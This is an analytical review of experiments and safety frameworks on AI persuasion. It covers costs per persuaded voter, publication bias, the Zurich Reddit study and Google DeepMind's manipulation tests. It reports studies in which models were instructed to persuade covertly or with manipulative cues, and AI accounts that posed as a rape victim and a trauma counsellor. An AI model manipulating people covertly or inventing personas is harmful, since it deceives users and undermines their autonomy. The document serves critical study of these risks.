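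A company could, however, favor one party across hundreds of subjects, which would give it many more opportunities to influence users. Velez and colleagues respond that outside auditors would also have more chances to detect the bias. Auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers changed. These checks would protect users only if someone ran them regularly and could tell deliberate bias from an ordinary update.

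### Voters in three countries and campaign advertisements

The experiments by Lin and colleagues before elections in the US, Canada and Poland resemble the overt conversation much more than the covert one. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A referee in the peer review file warned that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that distraction or cynicism could reduce the effect in a real campaign.

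The abstract describes the effects on candidate preference as larger than those typical of traditional video advertisements. The comparison is fair in that both effects were measured in people who were exposed, since the advertising figures come from earlier experiments that showed people the advertisements. But it does not show that a chatbot would win more votes than an advertising campaign, because advertisements can reach people who would never agree to a political conversation.

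The comparison has two other weaknesses. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* points out that the advertising experiments used different participants and settings. Lin and colleagues also compared chatbots supporting opposite candidates, whereas advertising experiments usually compare an advertisement with something unrelated. Using an unrelated comparison would produce a smaller difference even if the advertisement were just as persuasive as the chatbot.

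Testing both in the same survey avoids these problems. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. The second compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. The advertisements were more persuasive by 0.06 points on the five-point scale and won over about the same share of people.

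Newer models did better. In the August 2025 experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, conversations with four models raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video. The models may have become better at arguing, but the median chatbot also wrote 614 words per conversation, about twice as many as in the earlier experiments. The conversations also took longer than the video, which lasted a minute or less.

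Outside surveys, effects are usually much smaller. In a review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact in general elections had an average persuasive effect close to zero. Ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. The table shows why readers should check which people's outcomes are included in an average effect.

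| Influence | Outcome | Effect, in percentage points | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation, August 2025 | Support for the tuition policy | 20.3 | People paid to talk |
| Short video in the same survey | Support for the tuition policy | 13.5 | People paid to watch |
| Door-to-door canvassing, 1998 | Turnout | 2.4 | Everyone assigned a visit, with 27% of households reached |
| Eight weeks of covert AI argument | Hypothetical vote on basic income | 1 | Everyone assigned, 60% of whom encountered the subject |
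| Ordinary campaign texts, 2018 | Turnout | 0.25 | Everyone assigned to receive texts |

Velez and colleagues mix the two kinds of average when they describe their covert effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale as comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate. The advertising figure comes from 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck in which participants were shown the advertisements, while the covert figure includes people who never encountered the argument. Among those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.094 points, nearly twice as large.

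### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues also estimated what a campaign would pay to reach people. This is the source of the widely repeated figure of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The calculation is:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / effect on each person reached

For both methods, the researchers started from an effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what remained after a month in their first experiment. They reduced it for advertising, because people pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid survey. Twelve academics and campaign professionals estimated how much of the effect would survive in YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median estimate was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, which left an effect of 0.05 percentage points. At 5 cents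 per view, the cost is $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. Its cost therefore depended only on what they had paid to get people to talk.

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey platform | $2.39 | $48 |

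The ranking depends almost entirely on the assumption that 1% of the advertisement's effect survives. If a share s survives, the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 / (0.05 × s), or 1/s dollars. At the median expert's estimate of 14%, that is about $7, far below any of the chatbot figures. Advertising becomes cheaper than every chatbot method once slightly more than 2% of its effect survives.

Chen and colleagues state these assumptions openly. Favouring the chatbot also suited their purpose, because they wanted to know whether AI posed a substantially greater threat than existing methods, and they concluded that it did not yet. But other writers repeat the figures without this context. Simon cites them to support his claim that AI persuasion is, at least in theory, "dirt cheap."

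The chatbot costs also come from very small trials. The unpaid advertisements produced only 55 conversations and the paid ones 102, counting anyone who sent at least one message. Only 73 people in the paid trial sent two or more, and counting only them raises the cost from $53 to about $73. A "persuaded voter" here means one additional supporter of a tuition policy, who may not vote differently because of it.

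Reach was the larger problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 0.9% had a conversation of at least two messages. Multiplying that share by a 5-point effect gives a population effect of 0.044 percentage points, almost the same as the heavily reduced estimate for YouTube. Recruiting through Prolific could not solve this, because it had only about 110,000 active users in the US.

### Whether survey experiments overstate or understate the risk

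Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy. Simon agrees that persuading someone who is listening is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is harder. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which gives this view some support. Although the midterms were about five weeks away, only 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are also likely to be politically engaged and to hold opinions that are harder to change.

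A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can reach a large share of people. In the field experiment, the chatbot brought up basic income in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, yet 60% of the group had at least one such conversation. If someone has 80 conversations over eight weeks, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance that at least one is about an election is 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about 34%. The real share of users is probably lower, because people who talk about politics tend to do so repeatedly.

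Survey experiments could instead understate the risk. Participants usually use an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas people return to their own assistant every day, may trust it more and may have told it a great deal about themselves. In the field experiment, the effect did not grow over the four weeks, although many participants rarely encountered an argument. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four weeks may also be too short for people to develop the trust they place in an assistant they have used for years.

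The best reason to worry is the number of people a chatbot company can reach. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If a company shifted the vote by 1 percentage point among 50 million voters who used its chatbot, the side it favored would gain 500,000 votes. The interval from the field experiment is consistent with both no gain and a gain of 1.85 million votes.

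Much of the disagreement comes from people considering different persuaders. A campaign has to pay for every conversation, so getting people's attention is a serious obstacle. A chatbot company already has its users' attention, so the cost per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues calculated does not apply to it. Its main obstacles are that few conversations offer a natural opening, brief mentions have weak effects, and it could be caught.

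### AI campaign texts in 2026

Campaigns have begun trying to get voters' attention by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported shortly before the November midterms that a growing number of campaigns were using chatbots to text voters, sometimes to change their minds. A Republican strategist quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) said that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

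Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group supporting Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election used a virtual assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the group hired Convos, an AI texting company, to message more than 1 million voters. Taylor won, but that alone does not show that the texts helped.

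The most useful figures on reach come from Vector Political, another company that sells the technology. One of its partners told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That works out to 0.5% to 2% of all recipients. By July, the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.

If each conversation had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, 25,000 conversations would produce 1,250 additional supporters, or one for every 2,000 texts. That estimate is probably optimistic, since people may give a text conversation with a campaign less attention than paid participants give a survey. Some will also know from the start that they are talking to a machine. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in the first message, NPR reported.

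Campaigns would struggle to measure an average effect as small as one extra supporter per 2,000 texts, or 0.05 percentage points. If support starts near 50%, a campaign would need to survey about 16 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would do better to wait until voters reply, then randomly assign them to a persuasive chatbot or one that only answers practical questions about voting. With about 1,600 people in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

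## Publication bias and selective reporting

A campaign has little reason to announce that its texts changed nobody's mind, and researchers who find no effect may never write up the experiment. Published effects can therefore be larger than the true ones even when every published study is honest and well designed.

### How a filter on significance inflates effects

Suppose the free-bus chatbot raises support by 2 points, and many cities test it with about 560 people in each group. The standard error, which measures how far a typical estimate strays from the truth by chance, is 1.5 points. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, above zero. The true effect is smaller than that, so a city gets a significant result only if it overestimates the effect by more than about 0.9 points, which will happen by chance in about 27% of cities.

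If only those cities publish, the average published effect is

2 + 1.5 × 0.328 / 0.265 = 3.9 points

Here 0.265 is the share of estimates above the cut-off, and 0.328 is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The filter has almost doubled the effect, though no city has made a mistake. The same calculation works for other true effects:

| True effect, in points | Share of cities with a significant result in the chatbot's favour | Average effect in those cities |
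|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 27% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 76% | 4.6 |

A reader who saw only the published averages could hardly tell a chatbot with no effect from one with a 2-point effect. Larger studies mostly solve this problem. With nine times as many people, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, 98% of cities testing the 2-point chatbot get a significant result, and those significant results average 2.03 points.

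### Egger's test and trim-and-fill

Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so if null results go unreported, the small studies that remain will tend to show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern.

1. Record each study's effect and its standard error.
2. Fit the line effect = a + b × standard error, giving more weight to precise studies.
3. Test whether the slope b differs from zero.

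In the bus example, published studies average 3.9 points when the standard error is 1.5 and 2.0 points when it is 0.5, so a line through these averages has a slope of nearly 2. Some correction methods extend the line to a standard error of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. In this example the estimate is about 1 point, half the true effect, so these methods can overcorrect.

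Trim-and-fill tries to reconstruct the missing studies.

1. Calculate the average effect, and estimate how many extreme results on one side have no counterpart on the other.
2. Set those results aside, recalculate the average, and repeat until the number stops changing.
3. Put them back, and add an invented mirror image of each on the opposite side of the new average.
4. Calculate the final average with the invented studies included.

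If most results cluster around 2 points but two small studies found 6 and 7, the method might add invented results of −2 and −3.

Both methods are weak when there are few studies. With a dozen results, one outlier can create an apparent slope or hide a real one. They also work poorly when the true effect varies between studies. Live conversations are expensive to arrange, so researchers may test them on fewer people than they would a written message. If conversations are also more persuasive, small studies will show larger effects even if no results are missing.

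Publication bias can be harder to detect in comparisons between AI and humans, because a win for either side is publishable. If only results showing no difference went unreported, the remaining results would still be roughly symmetrical, and neither method would detect the bias. The average effect would stay near zero, but the studies would seem to disagree more than they really do.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers health campaigns, warns that tests like Egger's often have too little data to determine whether publication bias is present. It recommends correcting for publication bias regardless of the test results.

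### Meta-analyses of AI and human persuaders

Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, averaged the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was as persuasive as humans overall but worse at changing what people intended to do. The paper appeared in August 2023, so the virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors it covers mostly predate today's chatbots. The experiments averaged about 450 participants. With that many people split into two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.19 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so selectively publishing significant results could greatly inflate small effects.

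The best-known synthesis for language models is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel published in December 2025. They combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which was not significant (interval −0.05 to 0.09). About 76% of the variation between the estimates went beyond what chance would produce, so AI may have been more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others.

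Egger's test was significant (p = .018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. In the abstract, Hölbling and colleagues take this to suggest a low risk of publication bias. In the appendix, they attribute the significant Egger's test to the studies being few and varied. This is possible, since one small study had an unusually large effect, which they suggest was due to its use of personalisation. But having so few studies could also explain why trim-and-fill added none, so it is not a good reason to trust that result over Egger's test.

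"Low risk" is also too strong because the tests cannot detect every way a study might be left out. The search covered only papers with "persuasion," "persuasive" or a similar word in the title, and researchers who find a large effect may be more likely to use such a word. The two health trials by Sehgal and colleagues, which compared chatbots with human-written leaflets, have no such word in their titles. Hölbling and colleagues also excluded four papers that lacked the necessary statistics and whose authors did not supply enough of them. If researchers report null results in less detail, this exclusion introduces another bias.

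The average stayed non-significant whichever study the researchers left out, so no single study decided the outcome. Publication bias is also unlikely to be hiding an advantage for AI, because the outlying small study favoured AI and a correction would probably make AI look slightly worse. A more serious limitation is that the search ended in May 2025 and the newest model in the seven studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is weak evidence about models released since.

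Decisions about what to include also affect the details. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies with 20,184 participants and 12 estimates. Its average effect was 0.01, which led to the same conclusion, but only 65% of the variation was due to something other than chance. The abstract did not report a test for publication bias.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) overstates what the meta-analysis shows. He reports that the model, the format and the topic explained most of the variation, and uses this to explain why newer studies with frontier models in live conversation find AI more persuasive than humans. None of those factors was significant on its own. The claim rests on a combined analysis that used all three to explain just 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise. That analysis did favour conversation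 over single messages, which is consistent with his explanation, but it also ranked the old GPT-3 models above GPT-4, which contradicts it.

### An automated synthesis

The newest synthesis, *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, July 2026), found a different result, an average advantage for AI of 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.23) across 20 estimates from eight studies. A team of AI agents searched for the studies, extracted the statistics and combined them in about half an hour, at a cost of $1.50. Egger's test was again significant (p = .006).

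Two of the new paper's researchers had also worked on the earlier meta-analysis. The paper describes the two results as similar because they differ by only 0.12 standard deviations, citing a convention that accepts differences of up to 0.20. That threshold is far too generous for this question, since it would treat no effect and Cohen's "small" effect of 0.2 as the same result. Only one of the two syntheses found a significant difference.

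The two also made different comparisons. The agents compared AI messages with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages," so the comparison did not have to be with a human persuader. They wrongly included one study that measured which messages people preferred rather than which ones persuaded them. Only eight of the 19 eligible studies had enough accessible data to use. The search ran in mid-2026, but the results include no model newer than DeepSeek v3, so the 0.14 estimate is no better a guide to current models than the earlier 0.02.

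### What happened to the evidence for nudging

Research on nudging shows how far an average effect can fall when researchers correct for missing studies. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* identifies a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues as the most comprehensive. It covered more than 200 studies and 440 effects, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Mertens and colleagues detected publication bias but still based their main conclusion on the uncorrected average.

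Maximilian Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated an effect size of 0.04. (Sebastian Maier, who worked on the AI syntheses, is a different person.) Their method combines many statistical models. Some estimate how much more likely researchers are to publish significant results, and others estimate how effects change with the standard error, as Egger's test does. The method gives the most weight to the models that best predict the data.

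Szaszi, Higney and colleagues applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022).

| Estimate | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, no correction | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 |
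| Maier and colleagues, most precise result from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, trim-and-fill | 0.08 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, only studies with adequate statistical power | 0.07 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, model of publication probabilities | −0.01 |

Every correction lowers the average, and most lower it to about a quarter of the original or less. The exact figure depends on assumptions about unpublished studies.

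The average effect of 0.04 does not establish that nudges never work. Maier and colleagues found about equal support for a zero and a non-zero average effect. For nudges that only provide information, the evidence favoured no average effect by about 34 to 1. For nudges that rearrange the options, the evidence was inconclusive, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues argue that effects vary too much for the average to be a good guide, and they identify default options as one kind of nudge that can work reliably.

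The most convincing check compared published trials with a complete set of trials, rather than relying on a statistical correction. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, obtained all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large US "nudge units," teams that test nudges for government agencies. Nudges in these trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

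Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of that 7.3-point gap, or roughly 5 points. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges. Without the bias, the academic effect would still be about 3.6 points, more than twice the government one. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* explains that DellaVigna and Linos assumed the government results were free of selective reporting because they had the complete record. They also used regression tests to check for missing results.

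### Choosing the best result within a study or company

A study can be selective about its own results even if all of them exist on someone's computer. Suppose a company tries 20 prompts for the bus chatbot, each with a true effect of 4 points and a standard error of 1.5. The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the centre on average, so the winning prompt will appear to have an effect of

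4 + 1.87 × 1.5 = 6.8 points

The winning prompt would again average 4 on new participants. If the prompts really differed, the winner would probably be better than most, but its first result would still tend to overstate its effect.

Choosing the best prompt is reasonable in a test of dangerous capability, because a criminal or a campaign would do the same. Using the same data both to choose the prompt and to estimate its effect is a mistake. The Choice Engineering Competition largely avoided this problem. The organisers tested the submitted reward schedules on 3,521 people, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report the results for every schedule.

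Researchers can also choose which outcome to report after seeing the results. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the information strategy was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, so reporting only one outcome could have made it look like a success or a failure. Writers can also choose among topics. Taherinezhad and colleagues put AI's advantage at 0.33 standard deviations for general persuasion, 0.18 for politics and −0.02 for health, so a writer who wanted a striking number could quote only the first.

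Salvi and colleagues reported all five conditions of the book-choice experiment, but a headline that gave only the highest figure, 61.1%, would describe only the condition with the strongest influence.

Companies have even more freedom, because they can test a model repeatedly during development and publish one figure or none. They also have conflicting incentives, since a high score helps sell an AI marketing tool and a low one helps show that a model is safe to release. For GPT-4o, OpenAI published a ratio between the AI and human persuasion effects but neither effect, so readers could not calculate either one. Researchers have no complete record of AI companies' persuasion tests like the one they have for the nudge units, so they cannot estimate how much selective reporting distorts the published results or whether it makes AI look more or less persuasive.

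### The unpublished Reddit experiment

Striking results can also influence debate without being published. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), counts how often a poster awarded a "delta," the forum's mark for a reply that changed their mind.

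| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details inferred from the poster's history | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful replies from the forum | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as humans. It also says the personalised version was approaching "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks." That claim rests on the AI's rank among forum users, and a high rank on one forum is weak evidence of what the AI could persuade people to do elsewhere.

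The main figures are also less certain than their intervals suggest. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded the 583 (55%) that were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post when no reply had convinced them, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success rate. If the three groups were of similar size, their rates imply that about 70 of the 478 remaining posts earned a delta. Even under the harsh assumption that every deleted post was a failure, the AI's rate would be 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%, which is about 2.4 times the human rate.

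A different denominator gives a similar figure. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 AI comments, or 7.7%. This is not directly comparable with the human rate, which counts a delta awarded anywhere in the thread that a comment started. The totals may also cover a longer period than the draft, which the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running.

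The AI also had an unusual advantage, because the system wrote 16 replies to each post and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. This did not bias the estimate, since the choice came before anyone saw the outcome, but the result describes the whole system rather than a typical chatbot reply. Some of the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The draft does not mention these identities. Invented personal experience may have accounted for some of the AI's success, and honest human users could not have used the same tactic.

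The draft became public in April 2025, after the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and asked the university to block publication. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but replied that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

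By then the numbers were circulating. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, for example, repeated the "three to six times" figure, while making clear that it came from a draft. This is the reverse of the usual publication bias, in which journals publish striking results and null results stay unpublished. A meta-analysis limited to published papers would omit the experiment, even though it might be most of what news readers remember.

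### Why the largest studies are less exposed

Nudge research relied heavily on small trials, but several of the main AI experiments are very large. The expert-persuader study by Hackenburg and colleagues includes 18,978 conversations, and the researchers preregistered all four experiments. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.027. That effect is more than 13 standard errors above zero, so practically every repetition would produce a significant result. Publishing only significant results would therefore exclude almost nothing, and a correction like the one for nudging would barely change the estimate.

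The covert effect in the same experiment has borderline statistical significance, and selecting for significant results inflates borderline effects most. But significance was hardly the reason to publish this study, since according to its title covert persuasion "has little effect."

Other writers have also drawn attention to null results and to evidence that AI's influence is weaker than feared. Simon, for example, advised against panic. Petrova (2026) reported in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that customised messages and long conversations with bots worked no better than a single basic argument. This interest makes null results less likely to go unpublished, but it could create the opposite bias if editors come to prefer studies that counter fears about AI.

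Large samples and preregistration protect individual studies from bias better than they protect the literature. The Zurich researchers had preregistered their experiment too, but it went unpublished. Small studies can also keep producing inflated effects alongside the large ones.

Evidence from real-world use is reported even more selectively than research. Tadepalli argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies have the technology but there is no sign of it working, so AI's success in experiments has not translated into real-world persuasion. The lack of visible effects is some evidence that AI is not a very powerful tool for persuasion. But a campaign with an effective method would want to hide it from rivals, and a covert operation must go unnoticed to succeed.

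## Influence thresholds in company safety frameworks and European law

Before releasing a new model, a developer may have to decide whether it could influence people dangerously. The effect measured in an experiment is only one part of that calculation:

additional harm = (people reached with AI × effect with AI − people reached without AI × effect without AI) × harm per person changed

Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to offer 100,000 people a fake investment, and 3 in 100 pay. Human callers would have persuaded 5 in 100, but could have reached only 5,000 people. The gang therefore defrauds 3,000 people with the chatbot, compared with 250 without it. An experiment comparing single conversations would show that the human callers are more persuasive, but would not measure the 2,750 additional victims.

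### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues published the most detailed method for testing a model's manipulative influence. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

1. Participants gave a starting view on a 0–100 scale. They rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or stated a preference between two food supplements.
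2. About a third read six cards, and the others exchanged at least five messages with the model.
3. Everyone gave a final view and then made two decisions. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see a financial adviser. The other involved giving up or risking part of a bonus.

The researchers gave the model the covert goal of promoting one side in both chatbot groups. They also told it to use manipulative cues, such as false urgency, in the explicit steering group, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the non-explicit steering group.

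The cards favoured one side too. In finance, for example, three praised one fund and three criticised the other. The comparison therefore measures how much more influence the model had than one-sided text, not its total influence.

Akbulut and colleagues converted the 0–100 ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. People who started on the opposite side had a "flipped" belief if they crossed the midpoint. The rest had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. A move from 49 to 51 could therefore count as a success even though a move from 10 to 49 could not.

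The researchers report odds ratios. The percentages below come from their counts of participants.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, explicit steering against cards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Flipped belief, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Flipped belief, health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
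| Strengthened belief, policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Strengthened belief, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Strengthened belief, health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Commitment in principle, policy | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Commitment in principle, finance | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Commitment in principle, health | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
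| Commitment of money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Commitment of money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Commitment of money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The largest odds ratio, 4.76, corresponds to a rise from 17% to 49%, and it is this high in large part because the finance cards were weak. With explicit steering, the model strengthened the beliefs of 49% of people in finance, a smaller share than in policy or health. If the finance cards had worked as well as the policy cards, the odds ratio would have been about 1.1. Akbulut and colleagues recognise the reverse problem in health, where they presented the cards as focus-group reviews and the cards were unusually persuasive. The flipped beliefs are better evidence that the model was most influential in finance, because it flipped more people there than in the other domains,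 while the finance cards were about as effective at flipping beliefs as the policy cards.

The effects on behaviour were smaller. The clearest were rises of 7 percentage points in petition signing and 10 points in the share of people who invested some of their bonus. Neither figure cleanly measures whether people obeyed the model. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and a signature counted only if the model had promoted that side. Signing could therefore rise simply because more people ended up on that side. The investment measure concerned each participant's own final strategy, and its definition does not require the model to have recommended it.

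### Manipulative cues and success

In the policy conversations, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative cue. But it did significantly better than non-explicit steering on only three of the 12 outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief outcomes in health. This suggests that such cues were not the main source of influence.

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they cannot show that cues explain those three differences. In the health conversations, participants rated the non-explicit version 2.78 out of 5 for knowledge and the explicit version 3.32. People may simply have found one version more credible. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health made it less engaging.

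Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while those that maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to change beliefs. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of tests. The model may have appealed to fear when an argument was already failing, which would make such appeals look counterproductive even if they helped.

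Another language model identified the manipulative cues. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Tests with simulated participants also overestimated how often the model used manipulative cues. In these tests, 64.5% of replies contained a cue under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people.

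Akbulut and colleagues also warn that results from one country may not apply in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The warning is sensible, but these comparisons combined all three experimental groups, including the people who read cards. The differences could reflect a greater general willingness to sign petitions or spend a bonus, so they do not establish that AI influenced people in India more or less than people elsewhere.

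### From the experiment to the Gemini 3 Pro verdict

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Its threshold for manipulation, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, requires substantial influence in high-stakes settings and severe harm beyond a baseline without generative AI.

The company published its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, four months before the paper on the nine studies. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the studies as the foundation for its manipulation tests, but the verdict was based on the much smaller experiment with 610 people in the UK. Google DeepMind reports that 421 of them were in the chatbot condition and 189 read flashcards. The chatbot had instructions to persuade and could use manipulative techniques.

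The company compared the results with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level to give early warning, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold. It did not publish a figure for either level, so readers can see how the chatbot compared with the flashcards but not how much larger the effect would have to be to change the conclusion. The cybersecurity part of the same report is more informative because it gives the model's scores on two sets of challenges. The model scored 11 out of 12 on the first set, which triggered the alert, and 0 out of 13 on the second, which helped to show that it was below the critical level.

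The missing baseline is a more basic problem than the missing figure. A world without generative AI still contains fraudsters, salespeople, political canvassers and advertising, and Google DeepMind does not specify which of these the model has to exceed. Flashcards represent only a small part of that world, and a model could easily beat them without being more useful to a criminal than a human accomplice.

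Google DeepMind also compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no significant difference in how much they influenced people. But even with 421 people for each model, the difference between two shares near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The predecessor is also a poor baseline for judging danger. If each new model were 3 points more persuasive than the last, five generations would add 15 points, yet a study of this size might not find a significant difference between any model and the next.

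The framework also lets Google DeepMind raise the alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original alert was too sensitive. But the company published no figure for manipulation in the Gemini 3 Pro report, so outsiders would have difficulty telling whether such a change was justified or just convenient for the company.

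The framework has a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which covers significant but not severe harm. It has no such tier for manipulation, so a model that helped many small frauds succeed might fall outside this part of the framework, although the company's other safety rules could still apply.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, with separate parts on threat models, drawing out the model's abilities and independent external testing. The Gemini 3 Pro report covered the subject in about three pages.

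### OpenAI's former category and other developers

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, persuasion was one of four categories of risk, and OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. A medium rating for persuasion meant that the model was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, such as an average news article, while a critical rating meant that it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests.

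The medium level at least had a clear comparator, but OpenAI gave no effect size for any level. A model's percentile in OpenAI's ChangeMyView evaluation cannot show whether the model could persuade almost anyone.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The new version focused on severe risks that were plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

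A good argument for this approach is that the harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people they reach, and a company can observe some of that only after release. But these measures do not show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, and they do little about someone who disguises a campaign as ordinary use.

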